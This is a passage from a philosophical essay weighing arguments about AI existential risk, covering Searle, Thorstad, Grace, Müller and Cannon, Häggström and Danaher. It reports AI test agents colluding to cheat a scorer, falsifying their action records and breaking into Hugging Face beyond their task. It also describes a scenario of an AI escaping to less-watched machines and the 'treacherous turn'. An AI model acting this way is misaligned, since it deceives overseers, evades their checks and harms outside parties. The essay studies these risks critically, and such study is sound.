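Hanna lists ten arguments. In several he concludes only that computers are not intelligent in the sense that we are, but in others he claims that there are things they cannot do. For instance, he holds that in some circumstances a computer cannot tell a left-handed object from its right-handed mirror image, though a person can, and that no computer can turn false or meaningless inputs into true or meaningful results. From his version of the Chinese room, he concludes that computers lack consciousness and so cannot match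 the "characteristic achievements" of conscious thought. But the thought experiment can't support that inference, because the man in the room gives answers as good as a Chinese speaker's.

Hanna calls AGI impossible, but he does not infer that we are safe. He observes that nuclear and biological weapons are not intelligent either, and that they could kill everyone. He fears that people who believe in the myth will put supposedly superintelligent computers in charge of such weapons.

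### Harm without desires

The standard reply to Searle is that harm depends on what a machine does. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, writes that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI comes from its behaviour. He notes that Google had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, although nobody thought the cars were malicious. Searle had conceded that it doesn't matter whether a computer that flies planes or wins at chess is conscious, but he thought consciousness did matter for malice. However, a computer might destroy us without malice, for example because it was pursuing some other target and we were in the way.

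Stuart Russell makes this reply through a thought experiment in *Human Compatible* (2019). Someone examines a program and finds that, when it runs, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race. The person then learns that the program will also be conscious. Russell says this should not change the person's prediction at all.

The reply works well for a chess program. In the 1940s Alan Turing wrote instructions for playing chess that a person could carry out on paper without knowing the game. That person might not know that "N–QB7" was a move, but could still capture a queen that an opponent left undefended. Dennett argued that the practical way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as if it wanted to win, whatever happens inside it. A player who refused to treat it that way because the machine has no real desires would play worse.

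But a chess program operates in a small world, where it has the complete rules and can work out exactly what the board will look like after any series of moves. It will never try to win by bribing the referee, because it represents only the game. So chess shows that something can plan without desires in a world it can represent completely, which is very different from planning in the real world.

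A virus operates in the open world, and it doesn't want anything either. When people develop immunity, variants that escape it spread, as if the virus had looked for a way around it. But a virus doesn't plan, so it can't prepare for a vaccine that scientists are still designing, which is one reason people can get ahead of it.

Together the two examples show that planning can happen without desires, and so can mass death. But neither example involves something without a mind planning skilfully in the open world, and a critic could say there are no such examples because that kind of planning requires a mind.

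### Understanding as a cause

The best defence of the argument from understanding is the causal hypothesis that a system without understanding and consciousness cannot plan well in a world full of surprises and other people. If this is true, the absence of understanding is evidence that AI will not become dangerous in the way people fear, and a critic who argues this way does not commit the Philosopher's Fallacy.

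The argument has some support. Damage to the visual part of the brain leaves a few people with blindsight. They say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess, they can often point to an object there. They seldom use such an object without prompting, though, which suggests that conscious sight helps humans start actions as well as guide them. Searle's colleague Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that people cope with the world through intuition and practical know-how, which no one can capture in formal rules. Also, only conscious animals are known to have planned a war or run a business.

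Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith give a more recent version in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that nobody can build AGI because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have shown AGI to be impossible only in practice, with current mathematical techniques. One could add that a machine might not need to model the brain perfectly to match its abilities, just as an aeroplane flies without being a perfect model of a bird. The evidence from humans has the same weakness, since a machine might not need consciousness to do what our brains use it for.

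Searle said that a computer model of a heart pumps no blood, whereas an artificial heart does, because it duplicates what a real heart does instead of simulating it. But simulating some activities produces the real result. A simulated chess player makes real chess moves, and an army can follow a plan of attack printed out by a program that simulates a general. To support the causal hypothesis, the critic has to show that good planning is more like pumping blood than like playing chess.

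The hypothesis also fits badly with the Chinese room, in which a man answers perfectly without understanding anything. If competent behaviour required understanding, he could not give those answers. The critic can reply that such a room is conceivable but that nobody could build one, but then the critic can no longer use it to draw conclusions about real machines that do behave competently. If a machine that behaved competently appeared, the critic would have to admit either that it understood or that competence didn't require understanding, and we would have the same reason to worry in both cases.

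Unlike the claim that a computer has no real desires, the causal hypothesis makes predictions. At least five seem fair:

- AI systems will lose track of projects that last for days.
- They will stall when they meet obstacles that nobody prepared them for.
- They will not organise themselves into groups unless people set this up.
- They will not allow for what an observer knows or is likely to check.
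- They will follow their instructions or fail to, but they will not recognise a limit and then go beyond it. (This one is closer to Levine's version.)

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A critic making this argument in 2025 could point to the failures of Claude, a model that Anthropic let run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they had cost, and once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer. In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* called the existential threat "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble". The paper found no sign of "autonomous strategic awareness" in the record from 2023 to 2025.

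The best evidence against this argument dates from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions on a computer, such as running programs, as well as producing text.) OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

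OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents assigned to them looked for ways to cheat, found that they could communicate, and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to disqualify any answer not obtained in the intended way. So they divided up the work of deceiving the scorer. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues to how the scorer worked.

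This counts against most of the predictions. The effort lasted for days, and new agents took over from earlier ones. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others adopted words such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid getting in each other's way. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances on the test, because the results would help the rest. At least a fifth of the agents in the sample showed an interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% made false entries, although all those the investigators noticed were small trials. The agents also recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, but more than 90% of the 533 already active on the board quickly joined in.

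Levine's tables and chairs would not have done this. The incident also fits neither of the cases Searle described. The agents were not acting entirely on their own, because people had set the test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

The investigators write that agents "believed" things about the scorer and "realized" that the attack was out of scope. Searle would object to both verbs, but one can replace them with descriptions of what the agents wrote and then did. One agent responded to the discovery of the message board with "OH MY GOD!" It may have felt nothing, but the break-in still happened. A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the investigators, suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating and hiding information had become useful ways to do it. Someone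 who accepts the reply from behaviour would expect this.

Even so, the agents were far from expert. OpenAI had never set up the check they spent days trying to defeat, so according to the investigators they could have cheated successfully with the answers they had at the start. They never found a general way past the scorer during the period investigated. Their cooperation sometimes turned into conflict, and some of them crashed their own machines. They also worked entirely with text and software, which suit language models better than factories or armies do. A critic can argue that this was not yet the open world, as long as he specifies before the next incident where the open world begins.

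The investigation took only six days, and there was so much data that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they describe these agents as often unreliable. They could not run the main model involved, and they did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

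Invented figures can illustrate how much a case like this should count. Suppose a critic is 60% confident that planning in the open world requires understanding and that AI systems have none. He thinks an incident like this had a 10% chance of happening if he is right and a 60% chance if he is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1/6, so his odds fall from 1.5 to 0.25, and his confidence falls to 20%. If he thinks hacking is a closed world, like chess, he will put the two chances closer together and change his mind less. The 20% applies to the two claims together, so he could also keep believing that planning in the open world requires understanding and conclude that the agents understood something.

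### "It only predicts words"

Many people dismiss such evidence by arguing that a language model merely predicts the next word, so it cannot really plan or reason. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy", which means describing a system's workings in simple, unimpressive terms and inferring from that description alone that the system lacks some ability. The same reasoning would imply that people can't plan, since a brain is only cells passing chemicals and electrical signals to one another. Both descriptions may be accurate as far as they go, but describing the parts of a system does not rule out an ability of the whole.

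Searle is easily read as making this mistake, but his argument, even if it fails, is more than a redescription. The New Savanna post sums up his view of the computer as "just electrons buzzing about in circuits". Searle argued that the simple description leaves no room for understanding because the man in the room does everything the program requires and still does not understand. He also had an answer about brains, whose biology he thought can produce a mind, unlike a program.

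Searle denied that computers understand, but allowed that they might do nearly anything else. Someone who says that a word-predictor cannot plan is denying an ability we can test, so the claim bears more directly on the forecast, though it has less support than Searle's. It would be a serious hypothesis if they named something that planning requires and that learning to predict words leaves out. To find out whether a model can plan, we have to look at what it does, because pointing out the redescription fallacy doesn't show that it can.

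### Where consciousness matters

What we owe machines still depends heavily on whether they are conscious. One agent declined to take part in the attack because it judged the activity malicious. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation* also appeared, asked for the agent's name so that people could honour and remember "virtuous agents". If Searle is right, there is nobody to honour, but if he is wrong and the agents had some kind of experience, giving hundreds of them impossible tasks and shutting them down may have wronged them. Their behaviour can't easily settle the question, because a model trained on human writing will produce expressions of excitement or distress whether or not it feels anything.

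Mistakes about consciousness can also lead people to do harm. Searle did not reassure Ned O'Gorman, who wrote the article in The Hedgehog Review, because O'Gorman thought the greater danger was that we already treat computers as though they believe and desire things. A man who leaves his wife for a chatbot because he thinks it loves him has made a mistake that Searle's argument might have helped him avoid.

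The argument also bears on how bad a catastrophe would be. Hanna quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, who is untroubled by human extinction because our intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". If Searle is right about computers, programs alone could not carry on that consciousness. Machines might run the world after us without experiencing anything, which would make our extinction a greater loss but would not make it less likely.

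## Criticisms of AI risk that the charge does not reach

Rao and Searle both rely on claims about what minds or words must be like. Many other critics of AI risk argue from politics, engineering or economics and never say that anyone is confused. Their arguments may be wrong for other reasons, but they don't commit the Philosopher's Fallacy.

### Three popular arguments

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three arguments that often appear in the press. They set out each in numbered premises, without claiming that any particular critic would accept them all.

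According to the Distraction Argument, talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions. The argument's first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts people from present harms.

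Both premises are empirical, so people can check them against budgets and laws. Swoboda and colleagues do this and find little support for either. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry about AI risk. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible.

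The Distraction Argument's conclusion does not settle how dangerous AI is. Someone could accept it and still expect AI to kill everyone, but regret that saying so makes facial recognition harder to regulate. A critic who inferred that the danger is unreal would be making a mistake, but he would be arguing from the effects of an idea rather than from a fault in it.

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, malice and lack of foresight. On this view, people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings, which they have good reasons to do anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

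The conceptual problem in this argument lies in the critics' own notion of "frailty". If it means something fairly specific, such as recklessness, the first premise is doubtful, because researchers who work separately and responsibly might still produce something dangerous between them. The critic can answer that failing to coordinate is also a frailty. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that, on that standard, every technological disaster comes from frailty, so the premise is true but gives no practical guidance. They add that people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They conclude only that the critics haven't shown such research to be unnecessary, since a flaw in the critics' concept doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

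The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument grants that superintelligence is a coherent idea and that one might appear with goals opposed to ours, so it can't be an argument from confusion. It says that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had built it, given up control of the energy and chips it needs, automated the whole economy, given it access to weapons of mass destruction, and then failed to switch it off. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, "don't build one," applies to the first of these checkpoints, but people could intervene at any of them.

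All but the first of these checkpoints come after the superintelligence exists, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they would hold. They expect a superintelligence to get around them, for example by making money on financial markets or by impersonating people. This relies on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers planning, persuasion and nearly everything else. A definition can't show that the machines people build will be persuasive. A defender of the argument could expect machines that are excellent at chemistry but bad at dealing with people, and say that the checkpoints would stop those.

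The argument also depends on whether the checkpoints would fail together. If each of the five had a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous system (an invented figure) and they failed independently, the system would have about a 1% chance of getting past all of them (0.4⁵). But if a system that could deceive its way past one of the four later checkpoints could also deceive its way past the other three, the chance would be 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Whether the checkpoints would fail together is a question about security and politics. People might also not intervene even if they could.

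### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against the idea that self-improving machines will soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. According to the hypothesis, their general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until humanity's fate depends on them.

Thorstad, a philosopher, notes that other critics have questioned whether "general intelligence" is a cogent concept, and he calls their concerns "well taken". He sets them aside because many AI researchers are happy to use the concept and he thinks he can defeat the hypothesis without disputing it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the concept makes sense and that machines may come close to human intelligence.

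Thorstad makes one exception, for the claim that machine intelligence has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. That is roughly 25 doublings, one every two years, which is the rate of hardware improvement under Moore's law. Hardware may well have improved that much, but Thorstad asks for a notion of intelligence on which a claim of this size is true and also supports the hypothesis. He is asking whether the evidence concerns the same quantity as the forecast, and he doesn't infer from the lack of an answer that machines will stay harmless.

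Most of his case is about growth. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that would take 20 years. These are both examples of exponential growth, and most people who predict an intelligence explosion have something faster in mind. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as the quantity gets larger. In the simplest case,

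*I*(*t*) = *I*₀ / (1 − *t*/*T*),

where *I*₀ is the starting level and *T* is the date at which the formula gives infinity. Intelligence has doubled halfway to *T*, grown tenfold at 90% of the way, and grown a thousandfold at 99.9%. Bostrom's model is a variant in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

Growth like this seldom lasts. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would be infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion and growing more slowly. So Thorstad thinks believers in the hypothesis must show that machine intelligence is accelerating now and that it will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude.

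He also argues that good ideas get harder to find because the easier ones are found first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies kept putting more people and money into semiconductor research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold over that period.

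This is a strong objection if human beings are doing the research, but self-improving machines would add to the research effort as they got better. Suppose that effort grows in proportion to *I*^α, while the productivity of each unit of effort falls in proportion to *I*^−β. The yearly growth rate is then

*g* = *c* × *I*^(α − β),

where *c* is a constant. If α is greater than β, growth accelerates. If they are equal, it is exponential, and if α is smaller, it slows down. Thorstad's examples suggest that β is above zero, but to rule out an explosion he needs it to be at least as large as α.

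His own figures for semiconductors give a rough idea of β. Chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, an improvement of about three-million-fold, while research productivity fell eighteenfold, which makes β about 0.2. If research on AI behaved the same way, α wouldn't have to be very large for growth to accelerate. It might still be too small, because chip factories take time to build even with better software. The figures also measure chip capacity, which is not the same thing as intelligence.

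Thorstad says it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. Falling productivity alone doesn't justify that much confidence, but it is only one of his five reasons. He also argues that the hypothesis is so extraordinary that it starts with a low probability and would need very strong evidence to become credible. A critic needs this low starting probability to get from "unsupported" to "unlikely". Someone could dispute it, but it doesn't come from a confusion about intelligence.

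His argument also passes the restatement test, because it applies just as well to a machine's ability to do AI research, whether or not anyone calls that ability intelligence. However, it applies only to forecasts that need an explosion, so it does not answer the argument from "supernumerosity", the danger from sheer numbers of AI systems.

### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to find out where disagreements about AI start. They used language models to break down what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with researchers, executives and writers. The September 2026 version covers 1,943 conclusions about AI from 364 guest-episode combinations, so a guest who appeared twice counts twice.

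Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI and broke it down into conclusions and premises. A third compared and combined their work. The models sorted the premises into five types and added any unstated premise the conclusion seemed to need. Then they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for "root" divergences, meaning conflicts that don't depend on any earlier conflict. On existential risk there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, and the analysis of types covers 7,477 pairs.

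| Type of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Gradual progress gives people time to add safeguards | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | AGI will arrive step by step | 11% | 26% |
| Factual | Current systems already behave in unintended ways | 39% | 19% |
| Evaluative | The destruction of humanity is bad | 17% | 11% |
| Definitional | "Existential risk" means that humanity is destroyed | 5% | 4% |

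About two-thirds of the root divergences are therefore about causes or predictions, and very few are about definitions. Ten guests argued that nobody can see a path from today's narrow systems to a sudden superintelligence, which was the optimists' most common argument about how fast AI could become dangerous. Eight guests said that the danger comes from people misusing AI as a tool. Others said that machines lack the drive to dominate because they didn't evolve, or that a takeover would need more computing hardware than anyone could assemble quickly.

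The 4% figure is only a rough guide, because the result changed considerably between versions. In an earlier version, with 82 conclusions about existential risk, Truong and colleagues classified 17% of root divergences as definitional disputes, several times their share of the premises. Even in that version, most disagreements were not about definitions.

The method can also hide bad reasoning, because the models treated each speaker as trying to be coherent and filled gaps in the arguments. Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher, argued that AI will develop gradually and that people will make it safer as they go, as they did with jet engines. He concluded that the "doomer" scenarios are implausible, and the models linked his argument to that conclusion by adding the premise that scenarios based on false assumptions are implausible. If a guest had reasoned "their argument is confused, so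 it won't happen", the models might have repaired that in the same way. The figures therefore show what people disagree about, but don't measure how often they commit the Philosopher's Fallacy.

The models may also have put some conceptual objections under other headings. For example, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that the case for AI risk contradicts itself, they classed his disagreement with Yudkowsky on this point as causal.

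### The clever machine with a bug

In the reconstruction by Truong and colleagues, Andreessen concludes that fears of an uncontrollable superintelligence are unfounded speculation. He complains that nobody can test such claims, but his main reason is that they are contradictory, because the AI is supposed to be clever enough to destroy the world yet foolish enough for a bug to derail it. The models worked from a summary of the interview, so he may have put it differently.

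Andreessen doesn't commit the Philosopher's Fallacy by rejecting the scenario as contradictory, because a real contradiction, unlike vagueness, would be a good reason to reject it. But the scenario is contradictory only if the machine in it is supposed to both have and lack the same ability.

A machine can be good at reaching its target even when a bug has given it the wrong one. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly when a mistake in their code reversed the sign of the ratings. The model still wrote fluent English, but it learned to produce the text people would rate worst, which in this case was sexually explicit.

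Yudkowsky's scenario, as the study reconstructs it, has the same structure. An AI being trained on internet-connected computers finds flaws in their security, copies itself to machines that people watch less closely, improves itself there, and leaves a decoy behind. The AI's only fault, from our point of view, is its goal. Each step takes skill, and nothing in the scenario requires the AI to be foolish.

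Andreessen could reply that a machine clever enough to destroy the world would understand what its makers had meant. It might, but it could understand their intentions without adopting them, just as a burglar can understand property law and still steal. The objection therefore also needs the claim that a machine that understands our intentions will adopt them. Four other guests in the study make a similar claim. They argue that a truly intelligent system would weigh many goals or reason about ethics, and so would not pursue a single destructive aim. That may be true, but it is a hypothesis about how intelligence affects motives, and it can be denied without contradiction.

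He might also mean that the bugs would be in the machine's planning, which is a stronger objection. If a plan has 100 steps and the machine gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). But a machine that notices its mistakes can try again, so the objection depends on how often it makes errors and how well it corrects them. On this reading, the scenario is less likely than it first appears but not contradictory. Either way, Andreessen's argument fails because a premise is false, and accusing him of the Philosopher's Fallacy would misidentify the error.

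### Grace on goal-directedness

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, criticises the concept of "goal-directed" AI without concluding too much from the criticism. The case for AI risk uses the term in two premises. The first is that several pressures will make advanced AI systems goal-directed, including the money to be made from machines that can pursue an objective on their own. The second is that goal-directed systems with even slightly wrong goals would be disastrous. Grace points out that the term may not mean the same thing in both premises.

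One clear meaning is utility maximisation, which is always choosing whatever does most to bring about the outcomes one ranks highest. This is the meaning that makes the second claim plausible, because nearly everything in the world could be of some use to a maximiser, which gives it a reason to take control of it all. Grace imagines one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they are rivals if there might not be enough energy for both projects.

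A system can also push towards a goal without being a maximiser. Grace describes a machine made of a huge number of simple rules, each for how to move in a particular situation. Such a machine might tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to make the house tidier, and nothing in it would push it to become a more consistent tidier. She places systems on a spectrum, with an ordinary thermostat near one end and, near the other, a thermostat that would build a mining empire to keep the room at the right temperature. People are somewhere in between.

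She then asks which kind of goal-directedness each argument supports. Companies want machines that can work out for themselves how to meet an objective, which favours making them somewhat more goal-directed. But if maximisers tend to do terrible things whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers will not want to buy them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by surprising means. So the economic argument may favour only a fairly mild goal-directedness, far short of what the argument for disaster requires.

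Another argument does give a reason to expect maximisation. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to bananas and bananas to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the same fruit and less money. A system that noticed this about itself would have a reason to make its preferences consistent. Grace accepts that the argument is broadly right but doubts that we can learn much from it about real systems, because a muddled system may repair itself badly and end up with preferences as inconsistent as before.

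Grace points out that the meaning of "goal-directedness" may shift partway through an argument, a fault much like those Rao and Pinker find in "general intelligence". She says that how strong the pressures towards goal-directedness are, and how much of it would be dangerous, are empirical questions. Overall, she thought that the case for AI risk had quite a few gaps and that the danger was still a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

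Because she separated the meanings, later evidence can count for or against her view. In 2022 she guessed that the machine learning of the time produced something more like the rule-following machine than a maximiser. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 don't fit that description well, since they kept looking for new ways to succeed when the obvious ones were blocked. But the investigators described an effort to pass a test, and a system can go to great lengths to pass a test without aiming to control everything that might help.

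## The same charge against those who warn of AI risk

Grace worried that "goal-directed" changes its meaning partway through the case for AI risk. Müller and Cannon (2021) had made the same complaint about "intelligence" a year earlier in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. If they are right, people who warn of AI risk are basing a forecast on a muddled concept, and any who accuse their critics of something similar are open to the same charge.

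### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon, who are philosophers, reconstruct the case for AI risk like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They call line 1 the singularity claim. Line 2 is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. This version depends on the concept of intelligence, unlike the two premises that Cappelen and colleagues discuss.

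Müller and Cannon think lines 1 and 2 are both true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In line 1 it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. In line 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching whatever goal one already has. A chess computer, for example, can get better at chess without acquiring any other goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, line 3 doesn't follow.

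Müller and Cannon then check whether either meaning of "intelligence" would work in both lines. Suppose it means general intelligence in both. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that surpassed us at nearly everything would be unable to reflect on its goals in this way, so they doubt that general intelligence can be combined with any goal.

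If it is instrumental intelligence, line 1 becomes doubtful. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human but, like other chess programs, it represents only the game and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out which battles are worth fighting. They ask why a machine that could think like the general would never wonder whether its own goal was worth pursuing. They find it arbitrary that people who warn of AI risk expect a superintelligent Go program to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not to think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

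They conclude only that there is as yet no sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI, not that the risk is low. Their objection is an undercutting defeater rather than a rebutting one. They accept that a very capable instrumental AI could do great damage, allow that they may have made a mistake or missed a better argument, and think the risk is worth investigating.

### Häggström's reply

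Two months later, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any kind of reasoning that doesn't serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but thinks it would rarely change them.

His example is a machine whose final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for choosing between the two goals is how many paperclips each would produce. It will usually make more paperclips if it keeps its original goal, so it does.

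Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and orders it to care about ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it agrees to change its goal.

He answers the point about Go in a similar way. A machine may be able to consider a thought without being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes someone less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. If "better" means "wins more games of Go" to a Go program, then keeping a promise is no better by that standard than breaking one, other things being equal, and the program's intelligence helps it avoid concluding otherwise.

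This assumes that no standard beyond the machine's own goal could move it. Häggström admits that part of his argument is a little circular for this reason. He says that reflection would reliably lead a clever machine to act morally if three things were true:

- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
- Any such agent that knows what it is will act on it.

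He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. Even if it held, we might not be safe, because the true morality could require replacing us with something that feels more pleasure.

Some invented figures show how much difference this could make. Suppose each of the three claims has a 50% chance of being true, given the ones above it. The chance that all three are true is then 12.5%. If there is also an 80% chance that the true morality would protect us, the chance that morality saves us is 10%. Someone who otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10% should lower it to 9%. Häggström likewise concludes that the Tall Order reduces the risk but not to zero. (He puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10%.)

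The shift of meaning breaks the argument as Müller and Cannon write it, but one can repair it with the restatement test. If we replace "intelligence" in both lines with "the ability to bring about a wide range of results in the real world, even when people resist", no word changes its meaning between them. Line 2 also doesn't have to cover every goal, because the argument needs only the claim that a system with this ability could have some goal that would lead it to kill us.

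The remaining part of Müller and Cannon's objection is a prediction that machines this capable will examine their goals and give up the murderous ones. That might be true, but the evidence from humans is mixed. Some people who reflected on slavery campaigned to abolish it. But the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews were also capable of reflecting on their goals, and eight of them held doctorates.

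### From possible to likely

Even after the repair, line 2 is about what is possible. Bostrom claims only that nearly any degree of intelligence "could in principle" go together with nearly any final goal. Müller and Cannon picture this as a graph of intelligence against goals. According to the thesis, a machine could be at almost any point on the graph, but this doesn't establish where the machines that people build will be.

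The thesis is even compatible with a strong correlation between intelligence and good goals. A person of any height can have any first name, but people called Henry are on average taller than people called Emily. Similarly, intelligent machines could usually be kind even if a cruel one is possible.

The orthogonality thesis does remove one reason for confidence, the belief that a sufficiently clever machine would have to be kind. Suppose someone gives that belief a 40% chance of being true, and thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% if it is false. Their overall estimate is 0.6 × 5% = 3%. If they become convinced of the thesis, that estimate should rise to 5% but no further, because they have only lost a reason for confidence, just as a critic who refutes an argument for catastrophe only removes a reason for fear.

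Someone who treats the thesis as evidence that murderous machines are likely commits the Philosopher's Fallacy in reverse. They find that a description is coherent and conclude that something will probably fit it, whereas the critic finds that a description is confused and concludes that nothing will.

Bostrom doesn't argue this way. Danaher writes in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* that Bostrom combines the thesis with two other premises. The first is that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The second is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that machines with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to win at Go would both need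 electricity. Instrumental convergence greatly increases the number of goals that would be dangerous in a powerful machine, but we still need to know how likely developers are to build a machine with one of those goals.

Some people try to answer that by counting. Yudkowsky and Soares write that most possible goals that would make an AI enjoy acting friendly would turn out badly for us if a powerful AI pursued them hard. But if *p*(*g*) is the chance that training produces the goal *g*, then

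P(deadly goal) = the sum of *p*(*g*) over all the deadly goals.

The probability that training produces a deadly goal equals the proportion of possible goals that are deadly only if training is equally likely to produce each of them. Of the roughly 11.9 million possible five-letter strings (26⁵), only about 13,000, or one in 900, are English words. Yet someone trying to type a five-letter word will nearly always succeed, because they don't choose letters at random. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, segyges gives the example of phone autocorrect, which does better than chance even though it could never check every option at each keypress.

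However, Yudkowsky and Soares do more than count possible goals. They say that many different goals could produce the same friendly behaviour during training, so we can learn little from the behaviour about which goal a system has. Similarly, job applicants are polite at interviews whether they want to serve the public or steal from the till. Their claim is about *p*(*g*), and evidence about how training works can support it or count against it.

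### A machine that behaves well

Bostrom warns that testing an AI somewhere safe could fail to reveal its goals, because a hostile AI that was clever enough might behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop. He calls this the "treacherous turn".

Danaher, who is sympathetic to worries about AI risk, compares this warning with the sceptical theists' reply to an argument against the existence of God. Suppose a deer dies slowly in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow this only for the sake of some greater good. We can't see what that good would be, so there probably isn't one, and this is evidence that God does not exist. Sceptical theists reply that humans understand too little for their failure to see a reason to be evidence that God has none. Bostrom also appeals to the limits of our understanding, but he does so to warn against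 inferring that an AI is safe because it seems safe.

Critics of sceptical theism say it leads to paralysis. A sceptical theist who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding can't tell whether a rescue would prevent some greater good. Danaher thinks the idea of the treacherous turn might cause a similar problem. If an AI could hide its abilities, perhaps IBM's Watson, a computer that won a television quiz show, is already superintelligent and only pretending to be limited.

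Danaher sees two ways to respond to this suspicion. We can treat it as absurd, give up or revise the idea of a treacherous turn, and go on testing carefully. Or we can take it seriously, in which case we should be more frightened than Bostrom is and stop all AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but he thinks people on both sides need to decide how remote a possibility can be and still affect what we do.

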